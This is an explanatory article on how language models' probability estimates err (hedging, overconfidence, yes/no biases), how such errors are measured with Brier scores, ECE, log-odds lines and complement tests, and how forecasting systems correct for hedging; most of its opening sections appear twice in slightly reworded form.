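# Hedging, overconfidence, acquiescence and negativity bias in language models' probability estimates

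## How a model states a probability and how its errors are measured

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what text comes next. Because it will answer almost any question, people ask it for probabilities, such as the chance that a bill passes before March, that a claim is true, or that its own last answer is correct. Its estimates often err in a consistent direction. The direction matters because a correction that reduces one kind of error makes the opposite kind worse.

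Studies have found four kinds of error in language models' probability estimates. Estimates can be too close to 50% (hedging) or too close to 0% or 100% (overconfidence). They can also lean toward "yes" whatever the question says (acquiescence bias, a term from survey research) or toward "no" (negativity bias). Studies sometimes report two opposite errors for the same model. Part of the explanation is how researchers obtain the probability from the model and which score they use to measure its error.

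### Three routes to a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one in the prompt. The model then writes a figure such as "70%", which is called a verbalized probability. Formats differ. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requests a score from 0 to 100, while *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and rescales the answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also maps hedging words onto numbers. Asking dominates in forecasting because it works with any model available through a chat window.

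A second method uses the model's output layer, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, end the prompt with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" in one word. From the 100 most probable next tokens, they add up the probabilities of all variants of "yes" and, separately, all variants of "no", then divide each sum by their combined total so that the two add up to 1. If the sums are 0.57 for "yes" and 0.38 for "no", the token probability of "yes" is 0.57/0.95 = 0.60. The total before division is worth checking, because a low total means that most of the probability was on other tokens. In their run of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the median total was 0.968, so the division changed little.

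The third route is to ask repeatedly. Models usually draw each word at random according to its probability, so one prompt can yield different answers. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which predicts how survey respondents vote, runs each prompt K times and takes the share of runs that give one answer:

p = (number of runs answering "yes") / K

Ten runs allow only eleven possible values, and the standard error from sampling alone reaches 0.16.

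These three quantities need not agree. Suppose the evidence supports 60% for some event and the model always names the likelier outcome. Its verbalized probability could be correct at 60% while its frequency is 100%, because frequency measures how stable the answer is. Token probabilities have a similar weakness when the answer is several words long. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, which partly measures how predictable the phrasing is.

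Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They fixed each model's answers and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset; with the original prompt, they looked overconfident in all 20. Most of the difference came from the instruction in the prompt.

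Verbalized probabilities are also unstable, since the confidence a model expresses can change with the response format. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models how sure they were of their answers to factual and mathematical questions in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The three measures barely correlated (rank correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25). Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The models passed in 26.8% of those same cases, although the scoring gave +1 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, which makes answering the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. These are small models from an older generation, and larger ones may be more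 consistent.

### Calibration and the scores built on it

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The standard way to show this is a reliability diagram, which sorts the forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots the share of events that occurred in each bin against the bin's average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Hedging makes the curve steeper than the diagonal, since events given 70% happen more often than that and events given 30% happen less often. Overconfidence makes it flatter. Acquiescence bias shifts the whole curve below the diagonal, and negativity bias shifts it above.

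The Brier score condenses forecast quality into one number, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecast and observed frequency within bins, so despite its name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's observed frequency and the base rate, which is the share of all questions that resolve "yes". It measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

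*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports this split for forecasts by Claude Opus, Anthropic's larger model tier at the time, as 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The questions came from the prediction market Polymarket and resolved after a cutoff meant to exclude training data. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.215. Telling the questions apart lowered the score by 0.034, and miscalibration raised it by 0.012. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the score only to about 0.181, and lowering it further would require knowing more about the events.

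Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common summary of miscalibration alone. It takes the absolute gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin and averages those gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

The absolute value discards the sign, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes when defining the measure. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose four forecasters each put half their questions at 70% and half at 30%. The last two columns relate to the log-odds line, which the next part explains.

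| Error | Events at 70% that occur | Events at 30% that occur | ECE | Average forecast minus base rate | Slope a | Level b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 80% | 20% | 0.10 | 0 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 60% | 40% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Acquiescence | 60% | 20% | 0.10 | +0.10 | 1.06 | −0.49 |
| Negativity | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.06 | +0.49 |

All four have an ECE of 0.10, and all four have the same reliability term, 0.01.

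An obvious fix is to keep the sign of the errors. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) both describe signed versions, and both note that opposite errors in different bins can cancel to zero. This is more than an occasional problem for event forecasts, because subtracting the forecast probability of "yes" from the observed frequency of "yes" and summing over bins gives just the base rate minus the average forecast, which is exactly zero for the hedging and overconfidence rows.

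*V-ECE* (2026) instead measures confidence in whichever side the forecast favours. The signed total then shows hedging and overconfidence clearly, but level errors cancel out. In the acquiescence row, the 70% forecasts are too sure of "yes" by 10 points, while the 30% forecasts, which favour "no" at 70%, are not sure enough by 10 points. *V-ECE* avoids this cancellation by reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately (0.05 each in this case), though a reader would still have to check whether each came from forecasts favouring "yes" or "no".

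Another weakness of ECE is that forecasts can score well on it by staying close to the base rate, even if they barely distinguish one question from another. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their measures, confidence from the verbal labels had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated samples (0.037 against 0.070). But sample agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

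Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, report both kinds of score together with calibration curves. On 965 news questions, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had an ECE of 0.110 and a Brier score of 0.186 before they trained it on forecasting. A version trained with the logarithmic score as its reward had an ECE of 0.043 and a Brier score of 0.165. Both scores improved, but determining which way the original forecasts erred requires the calibration curve or a summary of its shape.

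### The log-odds line

Two numbers are enough to summarise the shape. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: 0 at 50%, positive above, negative below, and symmetric, so that 90% is +2.20 and 10% is −2.20. The model is a straight line on this scale:

log-odds of the observed frequency = a × log-odds of the forecast + b

A model is perfectly calibrated when a = 1 and b = 0. Errors in a, called slope errors, move estimates on both sides of 50% toward it or away from it. Errors in b, called level errors, raise or lower all estimates.

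- **Hedging** is a above 1: events happen at more extreme rates than the forecasts suggest.
- **Overconfidence** is a below 1.
- **Acquiescence bias** appears as b below 0: the forecasts are too high, so the line has to bring them down.
- **Negativity bias** appears as b above 0.

Hegeman, Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, use the same line with the same signs, calling the slope errors over- and under-extremity and the level errors over- and under-prediction. They use it because the reliability term measures the size of miscalibration but not its form. People in their experiment judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. In one group, the average slope began at 0.29 and the level at 0.13. With those values, the equation maps a stated 90% to a real frequency of about 68%, and a stated 10% to about 37%. The image classifier in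 the same experiment had the reverse problem, giving probabilities that were too cautious for its accuracy of about 94%.

The size of a slope error is easiest to judge from its effect on particular forecasts. With a = 1.73, a forecast of 60% has its log-odds multiplied from 0.41 to 0.70, which is 67%. The log-odds of a 90% forecast go from 2.20 to 3.80, which is 98%. A 50% forecast does not change. The first two changes are similar in percentage points, but the second cuts the stated chance of being wrong from one in ten to about one in fifty.

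Forecasts that average 57% on questions where 45% of events occur, for example, have a level error. The log-odds of these percentages are +0.28 and −0.20, so with the slope left at 1, the line needs an intercept b of about −0.5 to correct the error. This calculation treats every forecast as equal to the average, and widely spread forecasts need a somewhat larger shift. A b of −0.5 lowers a 90% forecast to about 85% and a 50% forecast to 38%.

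Slope and level can be separated only when the forecasts cover both sides of 50%. If every forecast lies between 60% and 90% and the events happen less often than forecast, a slope below 1 and a negative level fit almost equally well. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers clip them to values such as 1% and 99%, and the choice of limits can change the result.

Read in the other direction, the line is a correction. Platt scaling takes the raw probability p, meaning the one the model gave before any statistical adjustment, and returns

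corrected p = σ(a × log-odds(p) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

with a and b fitted by logistic regression on past outcomes. Extremizing, which moves probabilities away from 50%, is the case with a above 1. Temperature scaling is the version with b fixed at zero, and it has a hard limit: it can never carry a number across 50%. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that when every stated confidence exceeds one half and accuracy is below one half, no temperature can calibrate the model. The small model Gemma3-1B comes close to that case. It answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.687. Temperature scaling brought that down to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

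Shen also proves that no correction of this kind changes the ranking of the forecasts if a is positive. Platt scaling can therefore improve a model's calibration, but not its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Whether it helps with forecasts of real events depends on whether a and b stay about the same from one set of questions to the next, which has to be tested.

### A test that needs no outcomes

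Unlike these measures, the complement test can be run before events resolve. One asks the model for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability of its opposite, then checks whether the two sum to 1. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) define a signed discrepancy, the sum minus 1, and an absolute one, which they compute for each pair before averaging so that opposite errors can't cancel. A positive signed value means the two answers together give too much probability to whichever statement the model was shown.

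*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the classic betting argument for requiring the probabilities of an outcome and its only alternative to sum to 1. Someone who assigns them 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return 1. The paper also distinguishes between asking about the two outcomes in separate chats and in the same chat. Separate chats test whether the answers fit one underlying distribution. The same chat is an easier test because the model can subtract its first answer from 1.

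The test detects bias that depends on how the question is worded. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every statement it receives. It then gives an even-odds event and its opposite 62% each, for a sum of about 1.24. For an event whose true probability is 95%, the same bias gives a sum of only 1.05. Because the discrepancy shrinks as forecasts approach 0% or 100%, comparing two models on this test can favor the one that makes more extreme forecasts.

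The complement test cannot detect slope errors. A model that turns every 80% into 65% and every 20% into 35% still passes. Imel and Qi point out that a model that always answers 50% also passes. The test also misses errors about the event itself. A model that gives 70% to a war and 30% to no war is consistent, even if wars of that kind happen 20% of the time. On a reliability diagram, such a model could look acquiescent simply because the questions tend to ask about dramatic events. If a model passes the complement test but its average forecast exceeds the base rate, this suggests that the error comes from its beliefs about the world rather than from a bias toward the word "yes".

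A model's probabilities for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but failing this test is limited evidence about the model because the result depends on how the probabilities are obtained. Li, He and Li gave Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of statements of the form "the label is X" and "the label is not X", using text-classification items. With token probabilities, the sums fell short of 1 by 0.264 on average, and "no" was favoured for both statements in 196 pairs. With verbalized probabilities, the sums exceeded 1 by 0.054 on average, and "yes" was favoured for both in 47 pairs. The same model, on identical questions, therefore looks negatively biased when measured by token probabilities and mildly acquiescent when measured by verbalized ones. I think this is the strongest single reason to distrust any claim about a model's bias that doesn't say how the probabilities were obtained.

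## How a model states a probability and how its errors are measured

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what text comes next. Because it will answer almost any question, people ask it for probabilities, such as the chance that a bill passes before March, that a claim is true, or that its own last answer is correct. The probabilities it gives are often wrong in a consistent direction. Correcting them requires knowing that direction, because a correction that fixes one kind of error makes the opposite kind worse.

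Published studies report four kinds of error in language models' probability estimates. Estimates can be too close to 50% (hedging) or too close to 0% or 100% (overconfidence). They can also lean toward "yes" regardless of what the question says (acquiescence bias, a term from survey research) or toward "no" (negativity bias). Studies sometimes report opposite errors for the same model, partly because they differ in how they obtain the probability and which score they use to measure its error.

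### Three routes to a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one in the prompt. The model then writes a figure, such as "70%", which is called a verbalized probability. This works with any model available through a chat window. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a score from 0 to 100, while *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and rescales it. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also maps hedging words onto numbers.

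Another method uses the model's output layer, which assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, end the prompt with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" in one word. Among the 100 most probable next tokens, they add up the probabilities of all variants of "yes", do the same for "no", and divide each sum by the total of the two so that the results sum to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.57 and "no" has 0.38, the token probability of "yes" is 0.57/0.95 = 0.60. The total before division is worth checking, since a low one means that most of the probability was on other tokens. In their run of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the median total was 0.968, so the division changed little.

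One can also ask repeatedly. Models usually draw each word at random according to its probability, so one prompt can yield different answers. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which predicts how individual voters vote, runs each prompt K times and takes the share of runs that give one answer:

p = (number of runs answering "yes") / K

Ten runs allow only eleven possible values, and the standard error from sampling alone can reach 0.16.

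These three quantities need not agree. Suppose the evidence supports 60% for some event and the model always names the likelier outcome. Its verbalized probability could correctly be 60% while its frequency is 100%, because frequency measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. Token probabilities have a similar weakness when the answer has several words. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* averages the probability of every token in the answer, and that average partly depends on how predictable the phrasing was.

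In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers that five open models gave on four question-answering datasets, then changed only the text before each answer when they read its token probabilities. The average confidence score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model–dataset combinations with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt.

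Verbalized probabilities can also be unstable across response formats. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models how sure they were of their answers to factual and mathematical questions, in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. The three barely correlated (rank correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25). Of 15,000 numerical responses, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed in 26.8% of those same cases. The scoring gave +1 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, so answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A stated 90 from these models therefore did not reliably carry over to another format. The models were small and from an older generation, and larger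 ones may be more consistent.

### Calibration and the scores built on it

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The standard way to show this is a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts into bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots the share of events that occurred in each bin on the vertical axis against the bin's average forecast on the horizontal axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Hedging makes the curve steeper than the diagonal, since events given 70% happen more often than that and events given 30% happen less often. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal. Acquiescence bias moves the whole curve below the diagonal, and negativity bias moves it above.

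The Brier score condenses forecast quality into one number, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a constant 50% earns 0.25. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in each bin. Despite the name, a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's observed frequency and the base rate (the share of all questions that resolve "yes"). It measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

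Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, break down the Brier score for forecasts by Claude Opus, a line of Anthropic models, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved from mid-2025 on. The score is 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Always giving the base rate would have scored 0.215. Distinguishing more likely events from less likely ones lowered the score by 0.034, and miscalibration raised it by 0.012. Perfect recalibration would therefore lower the score only to about 0.181, and any further improvement would require knowing more about the events.

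Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common summary of miscalibration alone. It takes the absolute gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin and averages those gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / N) × |average forecast − observed frequency|

The absolute value discards the sign, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes when defining it. The table shows what this loses, using invented numbers for four forecasters who each give a probability of 70% on half their questions and 30% on the other half. The last two columns relate to the log-odds line, which comes next.

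| Error | Events at 70% that occur | Events at 30% that occur | ECE | Average forecast minus base rate | Slope a | Level b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 80% | 20% | 0.10 | 0 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 60% | 40% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Acquiescence | 60% | 20% | 0.10 | +0.10 | 1.06 | −0.49 |
| Negativity | 80% | 40% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 1.06 | +0.49 |

All four have an ECE of 0.10, and all four have the same reliability term, 0.01.

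An obvious fix is to keep the sign of each error, but opposite errors can then cancel to zero. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) and *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) both describe signed versions and warn of this. For event forecasts, the cancellation is more than an occasional problem. Subtracting the forecast probability of "yes" from the observed frequency of "yes" in each bin and summing over bins gives only the base rate minus the average forecast, which is exactly zero for the hedging and overconfidence rows.

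*V-ECE* (2026) instead measures confidence in whichever side the forecast favours. This shows hedging and overconfidence clearly, but the level errors cancel out in the signed total. In the acquiescence row, the 70% forecasts put "yes" 10 points too high, while the 30% forecasts, which give "no" a 70% chance, put "no" 10 points too low. *V-ECE* avoids the cancellation by reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately (0.05 each here), though a reader would still have to look up which side each came from.

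Another weakness of ECE, unrelated to sign, is that forecasts that stay close to the base rate do well on it. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had all their measures, recalibrated confidence from the verbal labels had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated samples (0.037 against 0.070). But sample agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

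*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE), Brier scores and calibration curves. On 965 news questions, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had an ECE of 0.110 and a Brier score of 0.186 before it was trained on forecasting. A version trained with the logarithmic score as its reward had an ECE of 0.043 and a Brier score of 0.165. These figures show a clear improvement, but finding the direction in which the original forecasts erred requires the calibration curve or a summary of its shape.

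### The log-odds line

Two numbers are enough for a summary. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: 0 at 50%, positive above, negative below, and symmetric, so that 90% is +2.20 and 10% is −2.20. The model is a straight line on this scale:

log-odds of the observed frequency = a × log-odds of the forecast + b

Perfect calibration means a = 1 and b = 0. A slope error, where a differs from 1, means that estimates on both sides of 50% are too close to it or too far from it. Hedging gives a above 1, because events happen at more extreme rates than forecast, and overconfidence gives a below 1. A level error, where b differs from 0, means that estimates are too high or too low overall. Acquiescence bias gives b below 0, because the forecasts need to be lowered, and negativity bias gives b above 0.

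*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same line with the same signs, because the reliability term measures the size of miscalibration but not its form. The subjects were novices judging whether white blood cells were cancerous. In one group, the average slope began at 0.29 and the level at 0.13. With these values, a stated 90% corresponds to a real frequency of about 68%, and a stated 10% to about 37%. The image classifier in the same experiment had the opposite problem, giving probabilities that were too cautious for its accuracy of about 94%.

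The size of a slope error is easiest to judge from its effect on particular forecasts. With a = 1.73, a 60% forecast's log-odds of 0.41 are multiplied by 1.73 to give 0.70, which is 67%. A 90% forecast goes from log-odds of 2.20 to 3.80, which is 98%. A 50% forecast does not change. The first two changes are similar in percentage points, but the change from 90% to 98% cuts the stated chance of being wrong from one in ten to about one in forty-five.

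An example of a level error is a set of forecasts that average 57% on questions where 45% of events occur. The log-odds of those percentages are +0.28 and −0.20, so with a slope of 1, b must be about −0.5 to correct the error. This calculation assumes that every forecast equals the average, and widely spread forecasts need a somewhat larger shift. The same b lowers a 90% forecast to about 85% and a 50% forecast to 38%.

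Slope and level are hard to separate unless the forecasts cover both sides of 50%. If every forecast lies between 60% and 90% and the events happen less often than stated, a slope below 1 and a negative level can fit the data almost equally well. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so researchers clip them to limits such as 1% and 99%, and the choice of limits can change the result.

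Read in the other direction, the line is a correction. Platt scaling takes the raw probability p, meaning the one the model gave before any statistical adjustment, and returns

corrected p = σ(a × log-odds(p) + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Logistic regression on past outcomes supplies a and b. Extremizing, which moves probabilities away from 50%, is the case with a above 1. Temperature scaling keeps b at zero, so it can't move a probability across 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that no temperature can calibrate a model when every stated confidence is above 50% and accuracy is below 50%. For example, Google's small Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.262, and Platt scaling, which also fits b, reduced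 it to 0.030.

Shen also proves that a correction of this kind leaves the ranking of the forecasts unchanged if a is positive. Platt scaling can therefore correct a model's calibration without improving its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Whether it helps on real event forecasts depends on whether a and b stay similar from one set of questions to the next.

### A test that needs no outcomes

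Unlike these measures, the complement test doesn't require known outcomes. It checks whether the probabilities a model gives, in separate answers, for an event and its opposite sum to 1. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) defines a signed discrepancy, which is the sum minus 1, and an absolute discrepancy, which is the absolute value of that difference, taken for each pair before averaging so that opposite errors can't cancel. A positive signed discrepancy means that the two answers together give too much probability to whichever statement the prompt contains.

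Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the classic betting argument for requiring the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility to sum to 1. Someone who puts 0.6 on one outcome and 0.5 on the only alternative should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return 1. The paper also distinguishes asking about each outcome in a separate chat, which tests whether the answers fit one underlying distribution, from asking in the same chat, which is an easier test because the model can subtract its first answer from 1.

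The test detects a bias that depends on how the statement is worded. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whatever statement it receives. It then gives both an even-odds event and its opposite a probability of 62%, and the sum is about 1.24. For an event whose probability is 95%, the same bias gives a sum of only 1.05. Because the sum changes less when forecasts are confident, the test can make the more confident of two models look less biased even if both have the same bias.

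The complement test cannot detect slope errors. A model that turns every 80% into 65% and every 20% into 35% passes, and so does one that always answers 50%, as Imel and Qi point out. The test also misses errors about the event itself. Forecasts of 70% for a war and 30% for no war are consistent, even if wars of that kind happen 20% of the time. On a reliability diagram, such forecasts could look acquiescent simply because the questions tend to ask about dramatic events. If a model passes the complement test but its average forecast exceeds the base rate, a bias toward "yes" is probably not the cause.

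When a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, the direction of the error can depend on how the probabilities were obtained. Li, He and Li used text-classification items to ask Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" With token probabilities, the sum for each pair fell short of 1 by 0.264 on average, and "no" was the more probable answer to both questions in 196 pairs. With verbalized probabilities, the sum exceeded 1 by 0.054 on average, and "yes" was the more probable answer to both in 47 pairs. The same model looks negatively biased with one method and mildly acquiescent with the other, so a claim about a model's bias means little without the method used to obtain its probabilities.

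The sum also doesn't show which of the two answers is off. Li, He and Li could find out only because exactly one of three labels applied to each item, which fixes the correct average at one third for the plain statements and two thirds for the negated ones. The verbalized probabilities averaged 0.009 too high on the plain statements and 0.046 too high on the negated ones, so the problem is more with "not" than with a general tendency to say "yes". Sensitivity to phrasing alone can also produce discrepancies, so a paraphrase is a useful control. Imel and Qi ran this control on three small models and found that the complement discrepancy was two to ten times larger than the change from rewording.

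### What "overconfidence" refers to

Studies use the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. In much of the question-answering literature, it means that a model is too sure of its own answer. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presents the same multiple-choice answer once as the model's own and once as the user's, and asks for a confidence each time. The event being estimated is "this answer is correct", and its base rate is the model's accuracy. When average confidence exceeds accuracy, the gap on the log-odds line can be largely a level error. Shen's eleven small models had median stated confidences between 0.80 and 1.00 on both test sets, while their accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. These results don't show how the same models would behave on an election or an interest-rate decision, where they would not be rating an answer of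 their own.

For event forecasts, "overconfidence" can mean that probabilities are too extreme (a slope below 1) or that they are too high. *V-ECE* uses the first sense, calling a forecast overconfident if the side it favours wins less often than stated. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* uses the second. Its signed error compares the predicted probability of "yes" with the observed share of "yes", and it interprets the sign as over- or under-confidence.

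The last two usages contradict each other on unlikely events. If events forecast at 20% happen 10% of the time, the forecasts are overconfident by the signed error, because they are too high, but underconfident by the favoured-side definition, because they give "no" 80% when it is correct 90% of the time. The log-odds line removes this ambiguity if "overconfidence" in event forecasts means only a slope below 1, and forecasts that are merely too high count as a level error.

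## Estimates pulled toward 50%

Two forecasting systems, one built on GPT-4 in early 2024 and one on OpenAI's o3 in late 2025, gave probabilities that their builders judged too close to 50%. Both teams suspected that post-training was the cause. The second team corrected for the hedging by extremizing, or moving the probabilities away from 50%, and its scores improved. But extremizing can improve scores for reasons unrelated to hedging. When researchers at the same laboratory applied the same correction to GPT-5.1, the forecasts got worse.

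### The 2024 hypothesis

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches for news articles, summarises them and makes six forecasts per question, three with GPT-4 and three with a version of GPT-4 that the team trained further on forecasting. The system averages the six, halving the weight of the one furthest from the median. On 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the platforms' crowds of human forecasters.

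The gap depended on how sure the crowd was. On the questions the team used for tuning, the system beat the crowd (0.199 against 0.246) when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%. It lost when the crowd was highly certain, and it rarely gave low probabilities. It also improved less than the crowd as questions neared resolution and the evidence became more decisive. Halawi and colleagues hypothesised that the model hedges because of its safety training.

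They supported this with the questions on which the crowd's forecast was within five points of 0% or 100%. On these questions, they report that the system's accuracy was 7% higher than the crowd's but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. Accuracy counts only whether a forecast falls on the right side of 50%, so the pattern suggests that the system picked the right side but gave probabilities too close to 50%. The accuracy figure is puzzling, however, because a calibrated crowd would already be right at least 95% of the time on such questions, and accuracy could not be 7% higher than that.

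A forecaster can also be less extreme than the crowd without hedging. One who knows less than the crowd should stay closer to 50%, and can have a slope of exactly 1 while doing so. In the Brier score's three-part breakdown, such a forecaster has low resolution but good reliability. That mostly fits this system. Halawi and colleagues describe it as naturally well calibrated, and they could not improve it with standard corrections such as isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve from forecasts to outcomes. The system did have a small slope error in the direction of hedging. Events with forecasts near 0% happened even less often than forecast, and those with forecasts near 100% happened more often.

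Besides safety training, the specialised model's training data and the wording of the prompt may have pulled estimates toward 50%. For the training data, the team kept only forecasts that had beaten the crowd. Because this selection could teach overconfidence, they discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's before training on them. In their best prompt, they also told GPT-4 to check whether its probability was too confident or not confident enough. No experiment in the paper separates these influences from safety training.

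Newer models show a similar pattern against prediction markets. In *TimeSeek* (2026), seven of ten models beat the market on questions it priced near 50%, and the models did worst relative to the market where it was nearly certain. Any imperfect forecaster would tend to produce this result. If a market price of 3% is exactly right, the market's expected Brier score is 0.029. A forecaster who is 12 points off adds 0.014 to that score, raising it by about half. If a price of 50% is exactly right, the market's expected score is 0.25, and the same error raises it by only 6%.

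### The AIA Forecaster

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues at Bridgewater AIA Labs, part of an investment firm, describe a forecasting system whose last step corrects for hedging. Ten copies of o3, each able to run its own news searches, research the question independently and give a probability. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, identifies disagreements and searches for facts that could settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised probability if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten. The last step applies Platt scaling to the result, with the multiplier fixed at √3, about 1.73.

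The team tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on data series such as share prices. Its Brier score was 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people selected for their exceptional forecasting records. The difference was not statistically significant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems have since reached that level.

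Alur and colleagues write that language models hedge toward 50%, probably because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer. They found that changing the prompt did little to prevent it. In their example, an event with a true probability of 85% receives a forecast of 60%. Correcting that forecast would require multiplying its log odds by 4.3, whereas multiplying them by √3 raises the forecast only to 67%.

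In one of two published excerpts from o3's written reasoning, the question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would be higher on 20 August 2024 than on 21 July. The model started from 62%, close to a historical rate of about 61%, and lowered its estimate to 60%, citing interest-rate risk and thin summer trading. The index rose, but that doesn't make 60% too low, since the historical rate was almost the same. The √3 correction would move the forecast to 67%, further from the historical rate than either of o3's own numbers.

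The other question was whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-metre freestyle would still stand a month later. From the record's 14-year survival, o3 calculated a chance of more than 99% that it would last through any given week. It then noted that swimmers tend to break records at major meets, which was a good reason for caution because the Paris Olympics fell within that month. Finally, it lowered its estimate from 98% to 97% to "hedge" against "low-but-non-zero unknowns". That last step is plainly hedging, but it worsens the Brier score by only 0.0005 when the record survives, as it did. The two excerpts show that o3 sometimes hedges its estimates, but not how often or by how much on average, because Alur and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

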